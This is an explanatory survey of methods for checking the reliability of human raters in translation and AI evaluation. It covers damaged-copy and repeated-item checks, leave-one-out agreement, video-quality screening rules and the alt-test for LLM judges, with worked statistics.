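Machine translation researchers developed a way to check raters with damaged copies without setting a fixed number of allowed failures. At the 2007 WMT workshop (now the Conference on Machine Translation), raters scored the fluency of translations. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.25 between raters and only 0.54 when the same rater judged the same item twice. Graham and colleagues wanted to use crowdworkers instead, and to judge them individually without comparing them to experts. Their method became known as Direct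 Assessment.

The workers on Mechanical Turk saw one translated sentence at a time and used a slider from 0 to 100 to show how far they agreed that it was fluent. Each task had 100 sentences in groups of ten. Each group contained seven ordinary machine translations, one exact repeat of a sentence from elsewhere in the task, one damaged copy and one translation by a person. The team made each damaged copy by picking two words at random and inserting them again somewhere else in the sentence. The two sentences in a pair were 40 to 60 judgments apart, and workers couldn't go back, so it was hard to score a repeat from memory.

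Each worker therefore supplied two sets of differences per task, ten between originals and exact repeats and ten between originals and damaged copies. The differences on repeats show how much the worker's scores wander when nothing has changed. A conscientious worker should mark the damaged copies down by clearly more than that. Graham and colleagues tested this with Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that both sets of numbers are equally spread out:

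t = (m₂ − m₁) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m₁ and s₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the differences on repeats, m₂ and s₂ are the same statistics for the damaged copies, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of pairs of each kind. They kept a worker's ratings only if a difference this large would occur less than 5% of the time for someone who treated both kinds of pair alike.

Rater C, the harsh but consistent one in the invented ratings, would pass easily. Suppose C's repeats differ by 5 points on average with a standard deviation of 8, and C marks damaged copies down by 25 points on average with a standard deviation of 15. With ten pairs of each kind, t is 20 / 5.4 = 3.7, and anything above about 1.8 passes. C's harshness doesn't count against C, because the test never compares C with other raters. It could still cause a problem at the bottom of the scale, since C gave answer 6 a 0 and couldn't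 score a damaged copy of it any lower. D, the careless rater, would mark damaged copies down no more than repeats and would fail.

Only 13.1% of the workers passed, and they had supplied 23.5% of the judgments. With a more forgiving test based on ranks, 35.7% passed. Workers who met the stricter standard supplied 62.5% of the judgments on Spanish translations, 10% of those on English and none of those on German. Graham and colleagues called the test a high bar and thought many who failed it had worked in good faith. With only ten damaged copies per task, a careful worker whose scores vary a lot can easily miss the threshold by chance.

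To measure agreement, the team grouped the slider positions into two, four or five categories and computed kappa. Their headline result is a gain of up to 0.101 within raters and 0.144 between them. The within-rater figure matches the four-category comparison, where kappa rose from 0.528 to 0.629 after filtering. The gain was larger with five categories, from 0.496 to 0.647. Some of this gain comes from the design, because the test favours workers whose repeated scores are close together and the team then measured consistency on the same repeats.

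The gain between raters depended on a second step, standardising. This means subtracting each worker's average from their scores and dividing by their standard deviation, which removes differences in severity and in use of the scale. The kappas between raters show what each step did:

| Categories | Raw scores | Filtered only | Standardised only | Filtered and standardised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
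| Five | 0.119 | 0.128 | 0.127 | 0.169 |
| Four | 0.174 | 0.180 | 0.140 | 0.260 |
| Two | 0.331 | 0.335 | 0.510 | 0.475 |

Filtering alone barely changed agreement between raters. The 0.144 gain is the rise from 0.331 to 0.475 in the bottom row, and standardising without removing anyone did better, at 0.510. With four or five categories, combining filtering and standardising was clearly best. It's hard to tell from these figures how much the discarded workers were harming the data, and the answer seems to depend on how many categories the analyst divides the scale into.

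Filtering also had little effect on the ranking of translation systems. In the German-to-English data, the best system and the two worst kept their places, while several in the middle moved. Graham and colleagues explained that random clickers can't systematically favour one system, so their errors tend to cancel. The errors cancel only if clickers score every system about equally often, and even then the clickers shrink the gaps between systems, as D does in the invented table.

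Graham, Baldwin and colleagues used a simpler test in their follow-up, *Crowd-Sourcing of Human Judgments of Machine Translation Fluency*. It ignored the repeats and checked only whether a worker scored the damaged copies significantly lower than the originals. Of 536 workers, 49% passed, and they had done 57% of the tasks. The easier test presumably explains part of the rise from 13.1%, but the workers were also different. Every worker already had an approval rate of at least 95% on the platform, so that entry requirement had not screened out the 51% who failed.

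Some of the workers who failed had plainly not read anything. The fastest finished 100 translations in 22 seconds, while workers who passed took about 10 seconds for each one. Others had spent plenty of time and may have lacked the skill, so the team didn't refuse payment because of the test alone. It checked each worker's average scores and refused payment only for obvious random clicking, such as by a worker who gave damaged copies 87.6, machine translations 85.2 and human translations 81.3. This separates the decision to use someone's ratings from the decision about whether that person deserves to be paid, which a single exclusion rule tends to merge.

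### From Direct Assessment to Error Span Annotation

*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the rating method of the same name (ESA), which succeeded Direct Assessment at WMT. The rater highlights each mistake in a translation as minor or major, then scores the whole passage from 0 to 100. To check raters, the team replaced part of a translation with random words of the same length. For example, "He postponed the meeting again yesterday" became "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". Each rater saw both the original and the altered version among 100 passages.

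Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, compared this with a version in which an AI model highlights likely errors before the rater starts. They put 12 checks among every 100 passages and made sure the AI had left the damage unmarked. The overall pass rate was about 65% for ordinary ESA and 69% for the assisted version. These look alarming for experienced bilingual raters and professional translators, but they average three different definitions of a pass:

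| What counts as a pass | ESA | ESA with AI highlights |
|---|---|---|
| The original scored higher than the damaged copy | 86% | 76% |
| The original had fewer marked errors | 54% | 61% |
| The rater marked the damaged words | 56% | 71% |
| Average | 65% | 69% |

Which raters look careless depends on how a project defines passing a check. Suppose a project gives each rater five checks and allows one failure, and all the ordinary ESA raters are equally likely to pass any given check. The project would keep only 27% of them if passing meant marking the damaged words, but 85% if it meant giving the damaged copy a lower score. Kocmi and colleagues thought missed marks mattered less in ESA, because a rater can lower the score without highlighting anything and the ranking uses the scores. When passing was judged by score, the AI-assisted raters did worse than the others, although their average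 pass rate was higher.

Raters also accepted fewer of the errors the AI had suggested just after a check (73%) than just before one (84%). Zouhar and colleagues read this as a slight loss of trust in the AI, which had visibly missed an error. A project that uses many such checks might therefore collect its ratings from slightly more suspicious raters than it intended.

WMT has since moved away from checks of this kind. Its 2025 general translation task left them out because they took up annotation time and had proved unreliable (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Instead, all raters of a language pair completed the same "control task", a calibration set that let the organisers estimate each rater's bias and reliability. Each passage also received two annotations, which allowed a further comparison. Dropping the checks is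 easier for WMT than for most benchmarks because most of its raters are professional translators, linguists or other vetted annotators.

WMT (2026) chose Pearmut for its 2026 evaluation. Pearmut can run tutorials and silent checks, but WMT had not yet specified the exact protocol. WMT also planned to use contrastive ESA, in which a rater sees several translations of the same text side by side. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) had tested that method on professional translators, using an interactive tutorial and duplicated translations.

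### Where checks go wrong

Ambiguous checks remove careful raters. In a pilot for the TikTok study, six raters agreed that one comment was about immigrants but split four to two on whether it portrayed them negatively. If the team had used the majority answer as a checkpoint, a third of its attentive raters would have failed. Suppose a study asks five checkpoint questions and allows one failure. If careful raters pass each question 95% of the time, 2% of them are excluded, or 20 people in the pool of 900. Replacing one of the five with a question as ambiguous as the pilot's raises that to 7%, or 64 people. Projects can reduce this risk by first testing checks on trusted raters and dropping any that they often miss. On matters of opinion, such as what counts as offensive, a check with one "right" answer may remove people for holding a different view.

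Easy checks have the opposite weakness, because they test attention and not skill. One rater in the TikTok study passed the instruction checks but agreed so poorly with the others on whether comments were negative (average kappa 0.13) that the team excluded that rater too. Damaged copies test a little more, since the rater must at least know the language. But noticing "squirrels" in a sentence about a meeting doesn't show that someone can tell a good translation from a slightly better one, which is the judgment a benchmark needs when it compares strong systems.

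Checks also become less effective over time, because people who do many tasks learn to recognise the usual formats and can tell others about them. Instruction checks are the easiest to spot because they look like nothing else in the task, so a worker can skim for them and click through the rest. Checks that resemble real items, or that a project replaces regularly, stay effective longer but take more work to write. The Pew Research Center, which runs opinion surveys, found that most of the bogus respondents in one of its tests passed a trap question. A rater who pastes each item into a chatbot may also pass without judging anything.

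## What do repeated items show about a rater?

A consistency item is an ordinary item that the rater has already scored once, so it is hard to recognise as a check. Because it needs no answer key, a project can also use it for questions with no agreed answer. But it tests only whether raters agree with themselves.

### How the check works

The builders first choose which items to repeat, usually at random, so that the repeats are about as hard as the rest of the task. They then place the second copy far enough from the first that the rater probably won't remember the earlier score. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, recommend at least 20 items in between, half the shortest gap in Direct Assessment, and a separate session if possible. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's ratings.)

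The builders compare each rater's two scores for every repeated item and reduce the comparisons to one number, such as the average difference or the correlation between first and second scores. If a rater fails to meet a set threshold, they may drop that rater, review the person's work by hand or give it less weight. The software in *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) combines self-agreement with agreement with other raters in a single reliability score.

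The simple rating model explains why no answer key is necessary. The item's quality and the rater's severity are the same both times, so they cancel:

first score − second score = first error − second error

If a rater's errors on the first and repeat ratings of an item are independent, their difference is typically √2 times as large as a single error. A rater whose repeats typically differ by 14 points therefore has a typical error of about 10.

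Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items. On a job of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, a 5% rate adds $250 to a $5,000 bill. They also recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, since fewer give a poor estimate of one person's consistency. To meet both recommendations, each rater must score roughly 190 to 400 items, and crowdworkers often do far fewer. In Thomas and colleagues' video benchmark, five repeats made up a sixth of each rater's work.

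A rater can look consistent on five repeated items by chance. Ying, Ghadiyaram and Bovik (2022), in *Telepresence Video Quality Assessment*, had crowdworkers rate 90 video-call clips each and removed those whose first and second scores on five repeated clips correlated poorly. They repeated clips of varied quality, which makes the correlation more informative. Even so, someone scoring at random gets a correlation above 0.5 on five pairs about one time in five. The team also used five clips with known scores, so a rater who passed the repeat check by luck could still be caught.

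A consistency check can sometimes use ratings that people gave before the study. Smucker and Chamani (2025), in *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives*, recruited users of a film-rating site and mixed films they had already rated there into the new task, 10 in the first phase and 50 in the second. They judged all 51 people in the final dataset consistent enough to keep. However, they mistakenly left the repeated films in the list from which participants picked the three they most wanted to watch, and had to discard the picks that participants had already rated.

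### Are consistent raters accurate?

Checking raters with repeated items assumes that people who give the same answer twice are more likely to be right. Williams, Goh and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Deja Vu* with 402 Mechanical Turk workers, some counting flowers in images of dried plants and others counting the Greek letter tau in images of ancient papyri. Each worker did ten counts, two of them on the same image. The second copy came either soon after the first or several images later, and half of the workers saw it flipped. The researchers compared the gap between a worker's two counts with the worker's error, meaning the distance from the true count. The true counts came from four specialists for the flowers and from published transcriptions for the letters.

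Workers whose repeated counts were closer together were more accurate on the flowers, but consistency had no detectable link with accuracy on the letters (a coefficient of 0.04, p = 0.56). A plausible reason is that flowers are easy to recognise, so most errors come from careless counting, which varies between attempts. On the letters, a worker who mistakes another Greek letter for tau will probably make the same mistake both times.

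The distance between a worker's count and the median count of all workers predicted error on both tasks. On the flower images, its coefficient was 1.02, against 0.68 for the gap between repeats. The comparison somewhat favors distance from the median, because the study measured it for every image but had only one repeated image per worker. Williams and colleagues used the true counts to measure accuracy, not to screen workers, so their study doesn't show whether repeats or questions with known answers are better at finding careless raters. They recommend repeats as a supplement to other checks.

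Their results also show that a project can't simply require identical answers. Of the roughly 200 workers on each task, only 26 gave exactly the same count twice for flowers and 40 for letters, according to the paper's table, although the paper describes most workers as perfectly consistent. The two counts differed more for images with more objects.

### How much change is too much?

In *XPASS-Vis*, Hayashi, Takahara and colleagues (2026) asked 145 people to score artworks, fashion photographs and landscape videos for beauty on a seven-point scale, and repeated 12 items of each type. They excluded anyone whose average difference between first and second scores was more than 2.5 standard deviations above the group's mean for any type. This rule and others against near-constant and very fast answers removed 16 people. The remaining raters still changed their scores by 0.7 to 0.8 points on average,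 and their first and second scores correlated at only 0.57 to 0.59.

A cut-off that depends on the group rises when the group gets worse. Suppose careful raters' two ratings of a repeated item differ by 0.75 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between raters. For someone who clicks at random on the seven-point scale, the average difference over 12 repeats will be about 2.3 points, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. The table applies the 2.5-standard-deviation rule to pools with different shares of random clickers.

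| Clickers' share of the pool | Cut-off for average difference | Clickers caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8 points | 83% |
| 10% | 2.2 points | 57% |
| 20% | 2.7 points | 17% |
| 30% | 3.1 points | 4% |

Clickers raise both the mean and the spread of the differences between repeated ratings, which loosens a cut-off based on those two values and makes clickers harder to catch. This probably did little harm in *XPASS-Vis*, which recruited most of its raters through a university mailing list, but it would be a serious weakness on a platform with many careless workers. A cut-off based on the median difference would move much less.

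*ESC-Skills* (Zhu, Dou and colleagues, 2026) had three people rate emotional-support replies from 1 to 5 and repeated 5% of the items. It used a fixed rule to exclude anyone whose two ratings differed by two or more points on over 20% of the repeats. Someone who picks at random, with equal chances for all five options, would differ by that much 48% of the time. Such a person would almost never pass with 30 repeats, but would pass about 21% of the time with only five. Someone who picks only 3s and 4s would always pass, because their two ratings can't differ by more than one point.

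Ghafouri and colleagues propose three ways to set a threshold. In one, a project collects repeated ratings on clear-cut items, such as answers that are obviously wrong, and sets the threshold 1.5 to 2 standard deviations above the average difference between repeats. This bases the threshold on how attentive people rate, but it is likely to be too strict for hard items, on which careful raters vary more.

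If a project can't do that, they suggest a rule of thumb that counts a change of up to 15 points on a 100-point scale as consistent, 16 to 30 as marginal and more than 30 as inconsistent. On a five-point scale, they count a two-point change as only marginal, so the *ESC-Skills* rule is stricter about each repeat.

Their remaining proposal is to ask how much a rating would have to change to alter the result the project needs. In the invented ratings, A gave answer 1 a 90 and answer 2 an 80, so a change of more than 10 points on either could reverse A's preference. This is the best-justified approach, but in a benchmark of closely matched systems it could set a standard that almost no careful rater meets. It is then more sensible to collect more ratings per item, since excluding nearly everyone would leave almost no data.

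### How often do careful people change their ratings?

How consistently a rater labels repeated items depends heavily on the task. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a single expert labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents. When phrases recurred weeks or months later, the expert's labels matched the earlier ones 99% to 100% of the time. The paper treats this as an upper bound, since repeated phrases are the easiest to label consistently, and notes that a second expert might have applied the scheme differently. *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) repeated 30 video clips in an expert evaluation. Self-agreement on the Italian descriptions ranged from a kappa of 0.66 for English-sounding phrasing to 0.19 for missing names. Each estimate is based on a few dozen errors at most, but the range suggests that low self-agreement can be caused by the question rather than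 the rater.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people who rate chatbots often have no stable preference to report. They analysed PRISM, in which people scored chatbots' replies during conversations, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were. The typical PRISM rater's scores for two similar prompts differed by at least 15 points 56% of the time, compared with 37% for the typical PluriHarms rater.

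These figures don't measure how often raters changed their minds, because most of the pairs were not true repeats. When the team examined 136 PRISM pairs with such a gap, only 65 contained the same reply, and only 44 contained the same reply from the same model. The PluriHarms raters never saw an identical prompt twice.

Three pairs of PluriHarms prompts come closer to being repeated items, because the two prompts in each pair are the same request in different words. A rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. Gaps of more than 30 points occurred 5% of the time for a harmless question about Goldman Sachs executives and 24% of the time for requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls. One rater scored one of the reactor prompts 100 and the other 0.

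To interpret such changes, the team sorted the 44 identical PRISM cases by their content and scores. It classed 25 as non-attitudes, opinion researchers' term for answers people give when they have no opinion. One rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 cases were constructed preferences, in which people form a view on the spot and weigh different things each time. One person gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced once and evasive the other time. Four cases looked like misreading or confusion, and one like a real but unsettled view.

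Of the two main categories, Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude or downweight non-attitudes. They would keep constructed preferences, which carry some information about what the rater values, but interpret them with caution. They also suggest leaving greetings out of preference datasets, or asking raters only whether a reply to a greeting is acceptable.

However, the sorting depended on the researchers' view of which content people could have preferences about. They assumed that nobody has a real preference about a greeting, so a large change in someone's rating of a greeting was almost certain to be classified as a non-attitude. The scores alone can't distinguish non-attitudes from careless clicking. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, and that demographic and psychological traits barely predict it.

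They also report that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13 points higher than the other half, and that filtering out inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix lists 17 changed verdicts in samples of five consistent raters and 11 in samples of five inconsistent ones, so some of the changes probably come from sampling different raters.

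This analysis measured inconsistency without repeated items, by comparing how much a person's scores varied among different prompts on the same theme with how much they varied within random groups of that person's scores. A rater who carefully separates mild requests from severe ones on one theme can therefore look inconsistent. The 13-point gap may partly reflect disagreement about harm, in which case filtering would remove the more permissive view.

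Projects can also respond to inconsistency by dropping judgments rather than raters. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. Their "slightly better" choices were too unstable to use, so the team tested its models only on pairs where someone had called one answer "much better".

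### When the check gives the wrong answer

Suppose raters A, C and D from the invented example score the six answers again. A now gives 80, 80, 70, 50, 40 and 20, and C gives 20 points less than A on each answer. D, who is careless, gives 50, 60, 60, 60, 70 and 50. A new rater, E, gives every answer 50 both times.

| Rater | Average difference between the two scores | Correlation between the two sets of scores |
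|---|---|---|
| A, careful | 5 points | 0.96 |
| C, careful but harsh | 5 points | 0.96 |
| D, careless, stays between 50 and 70 | 8.3 points | 0.00 |
| E, always answers 50 | 0 points | Undefined |

Repeated items don't reveal C's harshness, because it cancels out when one of C's ratings is subtracted from the other. A project that relies on repeats therefore still needs calibration sets or some other way to compare severity. E has the smallest average difference between repeated ratings. D's average difference is only a little larger than A's, and five of D's six changes fall within the 15-point allowance. The correlation reveals the problem with D's ratings but can't be computed for E.

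A rater who gives every item the same score will look consistent on repeated items. This is why *XPASS-Vis* also excluded people who gave the same score too often, and why Williams and colleagues removed 14 workers who reported a count of 1 for every image. Other consistent mistakes are harder to catch. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". That rater's scores will be consistent but won't measure what the project wanted.

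Raters can look more consistent than they are if they remember their earlier answers. Among workers in the *Deja Vu* study who saw an unflipped papyrus twice, those who noticed the repeat gave counts that were closer together, which suggests that they remembered their first answer. In the flower task, however, those who noticed gave less consistent counts, perhaps because they doubted their first answer. Only about 30 of the 402 workers noticed a repeat, so both results are based on few people. Williams and colleagues add that someone who spots a repeat may decide that the test is over and rush through the rest.

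The surrounding items can also change a score through no fault of the rater. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* (Knowles and Lo, 2024) found that raters scored repeated translations slightly lower after damaged context. A project that uses both damaged copies and repeats should therefore keep them apart, or it may mistake the effect of its own checks for rater error. Context may also explain some of the PRISM cases. One person scored the same polite reply to a thank-you message 100 in one conversation and 50 in another, perhaps because the advice before the reply was better in the first.

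Raters can also change their scores because they have come to understand the task better. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes two people who re-scored how subjective a set of texts was. Their scores moved even on texts where they had originally agreed, mostly by up to 25 points. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.68, more closely than either person's new scores matched that person's old ones. The set included texts on which the first scores had been far apart, which partly explains the weak match with the old scores. Still, the two raters ended up closer together, and a strict rule requiring consistent scores on repeated items could have excluded both.

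## How does leave-one-out agreement identify an outlying rater?

Leave-one-out agreement compares a rater's scores with everyone else's. It works on ratings a project already has, as long as several people scored the same items. Checkpoint questions and repeated items don't make this comparison, and both use up paid work.

### The procedure

The analyst sets one rater aside and averages the other raters' scores for each item that rater scored. The analyst then compares the rater's scores with these averages, usually by correlation, and repeats the process for every rater. A rater whose agreement is far below the others' is an outlier. If the raters chose labels instead of scores, the majority label among the other raters replaces the average.

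For the four invented raters, the results are:

| Rater | Correlation with the average of the other three | Average distance from it |
|---|---|---|
| A, careful | 0.97 | 7 points |
| B, careful | 0.95 | 11 points |
| C, careful but harsh | 0.97 | 22 points |
| D, careless | 0.11 | 24 points |

Any correlation cut-off between 0.11 and 0.95 drops only rater D. A rule that drops everyone whose scores are more than 20 points from the others' also drops rater C, who is harsh but whose scores a project could correct. Distance is the better measure only when the raters saw different items and their scores won't be corrected.

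The analyst has to leave the rater out because people always agree with themselves. Suppose k raters all score at random, independently and with the same standard deviation σ. If the average includes all k of them, one rater's covariance with it is σ²/k, which comes entirely from that rater's own share. The standard deviation of the average is σ/√k, so the correlation is

(σ²/k) / (σ × σ/√k) = 1/√k

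If four raters score independently at random with equal variance, each rater's scores have a correlation of about 0.5 with an average that includes them. With 25 raters the correlation is about 0.2, so including a rater's own scores matters most for benchmarks that collect only a few ratings per item. In the invented table, including D's own scores in the average raises D's correlation from 0.11 to 0.21. The increase is small because D's scores vary little and so have little effect on the average.

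The same error can occur between groups of raters. No single person scores a whole translation test set, so Proietti and colleagues combined several raters' scores into complete sets and compared the sets. If one rater contributes to two sets, even on different passages, the sets can agree more than they should. They therefore kept only passages that entirely separate groups of raters had covered, which left just 145 source passages in one test set from 2023.

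### How many shared items does it take?

A correlation based on a few items is very imprecise. Statisticians usually estimate its margin of error by converting the correlation c to

z = ½ ln((1 + c) / (1 − c))

They then add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of items, and convert the results back. For a correlation of 0.5 on 20 items, z is 0.549 and the margin is 0.475, so the 95% interval runs from 0.07 to 0.77, and the rater could be nearly useless or very good. With 100 items, the interval for the same correlation is 0.34 to 0.63. D's correlation of 0.11 is based on only six answers and has an interval from −0.77 to 0.85, so a real project should not exclude D on that evidence alone.

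Suppose a careful rater's true correlation with the other raters is 0.7 and the cut-off is 0.5. With 20 shared items, this rater fails about one time in ten, while someone who clicks at random passes about one time in a hundred. With 100 items, both errors are very rare.

The cut-off also has to suit the task. If r is the reliability of one rating and R is the reliability of the average of the other raters, a careful rater's expected correlation with that average is √(r × R). In WordSim-353, a word-similarity benchmark with 13 ratings per pair, r was 0.59, so the expected correlation is about 0.75. A cut-off of 0.75 would exclude roughly half of the careful raters, even though the dataset's averages are very reliable. With three raters and a single-rating reliability of 0.28, as in *Play Favorites*, the expected correlation is only 0.35. It is therefore safer to look for raters whose correlations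 are far below those of the rest of the pool than to reuse a cut-off from another study.

### Screening rules for video viewers

Laboratories that test video quality have had formal rules for this problem for decades. The best known is in the International Telecommunication Union's BT.500 recommendation, whose current edition is *Methodologies for the subjective assessment of the quality of television images* (2023). For each clip, the analyst computes the mean and standard deviation of the panel's scores and counts how often each viewer falls at least two standard deviations above or below the mean. (If the scores for a clip are far from bell-shaped, the limit is about 4.5 standard deviations.) The analyst drops a viewer who meets both of these conditions:

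- More than 5% of the viewer's scores are outside the limits.
- The high and low misses are roughly balanced, meaning that the difference between their numbers is less than 30% of their total.

Because of the second condition, the rule keeps harsh viewers like C, whose misses are nearly all on the low side. D's misses would fall on both sides, because D scores good answers too low and bad ones too high. Fora Soft's *Subject screening*, a glossary entry from a video software company, interprets balanced misses as a sign of random voting.

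BT.500 includes the viewer's own score when it calculates the mean and standard deviation, which makes it a poor rule for a small crowdsourced project. In a group of n people, nobody's score can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from a mean that includes it. The maximum is 1.5 for four raters and 1.8 for five, both within BT.500's limits, so a benchmark with five or fewer ratings per item would never exclude anyone. Careless raters also make one another harder to detect, as they do with the group-based cut-off for repeated items, because their scores increase the standard deviation. If a clip averages 3 on a five-point scale with a standard deviation above 1, even a score of 1 or 5 is inside the limits.

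ITU's *Subjective video quality assessment methods for multimedia applications* (2023), known as P.910, has a method that correlates each viewer's scores with the panel's, which is much closer to leave-one-out agreement. The method ignores severity, and it can catch viewers who are consistently wrong as well as those who vote at random. Fora Soft reports that ITU approved a newer edition of P.910 on 29 July 2026.

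Ying and colleagues, who collected the video-call ratings, decided against BT.500 because its fixed thresholds might not suit their material. They instead used a statistical model that recovers quality scores from noisy ratings. *ZREC: Robust Recovery of Mean and Percentile Opinion Scores* points out that BT.500 removes every vote from a rejected viewer, which can make the final averages less certain. Dropping one of five raters widens the margin of error by about 12% unless the remaining scores are noticeably closer together.

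For studies that lose many viewers, *Subject Screening*, guidance from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, sensibly recommends analysing the data with and without screening and reporting any conclusions that differ. It also recommends that researchers report exactly why they discarded each person.

### Rules for crowdworkers

Because crowdworkers rarely rate all the same items, an analyst may have to compare them two at a time. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), which had crowdworkers judge short arguments on debate topics, computed Cohen's kappa for each pair of raters with at least 50 judgments in common. A rater's score was the average of their kappas, if they had at least five.

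The minimums are needed because kappa is imprecise when estimated from few judgments. If two raters reach a kappa of 0.5 on 50 evenly split yes-or-no judgments, the 95% interval is still about 0.26 to 0.74. But a person who does 40 judgments and leaves never gets a score, so this rule can't remove them. The project also made at least a fifth of each person's judgments test questions, which check people who leave early too.

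Gretz, Friedman and colleagues (2019) applied the same score to 30,497 arguments with ten raters each in *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking*. The raters judged whether each argument supported or opposed the topic, and whether they would recommend that a friend use it as is in a speech. The average reliability score was 0.83 on the first question and 0.12 on the second. The same raters answered both questions, and the team had picked them because they scored well in earlier tasks, so carelessness can't explain the difference. People disagree much more about what makes a good argument than about which side it supports.

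A cut-off that suits one task can be wrong for another. *From Arguments to Key Points* (2020), which asked raters to match arguments to summary points, discarded everyone with a score below 0.3. That may have been reasonable there, because the remaining raters averaged 0.5, but the same rule would have thrown out the typical rater on the speech question. Gretz and colleagues kept people with low scores and gave their answers less weight instead.

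In *SLVMEval*, five crowdworkers checked whether deliberate damage to a video had worked. Matsuda and colleagues compared workers only on easy items, where nearly all the others agreed, for instance when four out of five reported a clear success. They flagged workers who repeatedly gave a clearly inconsistent answer on these items, such as calling the damage a complete failure. They also flagged workers who were extremely fast, or who were right no more than 20% of the time on tasks where most people reached about 80%.

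The team manually reviewed workers who showed several of these signs and barred the unreliable ones from later tasks, 227 of the 736 workers (31%). Looking only at easy items makes a project less likely to punish someone for an unusual view of a hard case, and the manual review gives further protection. The method does assume that near-unanimous groups are right.

### When the rest of the pool is wrong

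Leave-one-out agreement measures only how typical a rater is, so its value depends on who else is in the pool. Still, agreement with the crowd often correlates with accuracy, as it did in the *Deja Vu* counting study.

The table below shows the expected results when ten people score the same items and a careful rating has a reliability of 0.6. The random clickers are independent of one another. In the last row, six people share a habit unrelated to quality, such as giving longer answers higher scores without reading them. They follow this habit as consistently as careful raters follow quality.

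| Pool | Careful raters' correlation with the others | Careless raters' correlation with the others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 careful | 0.75 | – |
| 8 careful, 2 random | 0.72 | 0 |
| 5 careful, 5 random | 0.60 | 0 |
| 3 careful, 7 random | 0.38 | 0 |
| 4 careful, 6 with a shared habit | 0.33 | 0.56 |

Random clickers do little damage until they are the majority, because they don't agree with one another either. Even with seven of them, the careful raters still score clearly higher, although a fixed cut-off of 0.5 would exclude everyone. It helps to remove the lowest-scoring rater and recompute all the scores before removing another, since the careful raters' scores rise each time a clicker is removed.

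A habit shared by the careless raters is much more dangerous, because with a cut-off of 0.5 the project would exclude all four careful raters and keep all six careless ones. The remaining six would correlate at 0.73 with one another, so the data would look better than before. The project can't detect this mistake from the ratings alone and needs outside information, such as checkpoint questions or a set of expert ratings.

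The majority can also be wrong in good faith. If an answer misuses a technical term that most raters don't know, the one specialist who spots the error looks like the outlier. A low agreement score is therefore a good reason to read some of a rater's ratings before deleting them.

### A human standard for automatic judges

The same calculation can show whether an AI judge could replace a human rater. No human rater matches the others perfectly, so it is fairer to hold the AI to how well one person matches the rest than to expect perfect agreement.

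Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this idea into a statistical test, often called the alt-test. They recommend at least three human raters and say that 50 to 100 items are usually enough. The test has five steps:

1. Leave out one human rater.
2. On each item that this person rated, measure how well the person matches the remaining raters and how well the AI judge does. For labels, this is the share of the others who chose the same label. For scores, it is the typical distance from theirs.
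3. Compute the share of items on which the judge did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the judge. Ties count in both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin, ε, which allows for the fact that the judge is cheaper.
5. Repeat for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

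In the invented table, A, B, C and D scored answer 4 at 50, 40, 30 and 70. If an AI judge gives it 45, then whichever rater is left out, the judge is closer to the remaining three than that rater is, just because 45 is near the middle of the scores. With B left out, the judge is typically 17 points from the others and B is 19 points away. With D left out, the judge is 10 points away and D is 31.

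Calderon and colleagues proved the general version of this result. The best possible judge under their test gives the raters' average score, or their majority label, on every item. A judge that passes is therefore roughly as good a choice as one more rater from the same pool, but not necessarily as good as the average of five raters, which many benchmarks use as ground truth.

They tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed with at least one prompt. The exception was a set of expert comparisons between chatbot conversations. Results also varied within datasets. In describing photographs of skin lesions, all the models they tested passed on colour features but struggled with shape.

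Skewed scores can distort the test's results. On a set of news summaries, the small model Mistral-v3 matched human raters best by the test's measure, although its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with theirs. For one of the four qualities rated, whether a summary was consistent with its source, people gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral-v3 also gave it nearly always, while the other models gave it about 30% of the time. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare scores more weight in such cases.

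The paper recommends a margin of 0.2 when the human raters are experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers. In its tests of four models, nearly all passed on nearly every dataset with margins above 0.3, and nearly all failed with margins below 0.05. The paper gives reasons for its recommended values, but a researcher still has some room to choose a margin that gives the result they want, so it helps to fix the margin before seeing the data.

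### Weak raters and sparse data

An AI judge can more easily beat human raters when those raters are poor. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could misuse the test by recruiting weak raters, and they want researchers always to publish how well the humans agreed. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) shows why this is useful. Its AI judge beat all three human raters on 58 items, but the humans' average kappa with one another was only 0.29, compared with 0.44 between the judge and the humans. The judge was clearly the more consistent rater, but that is little evidence of whether any of them had the right answers.

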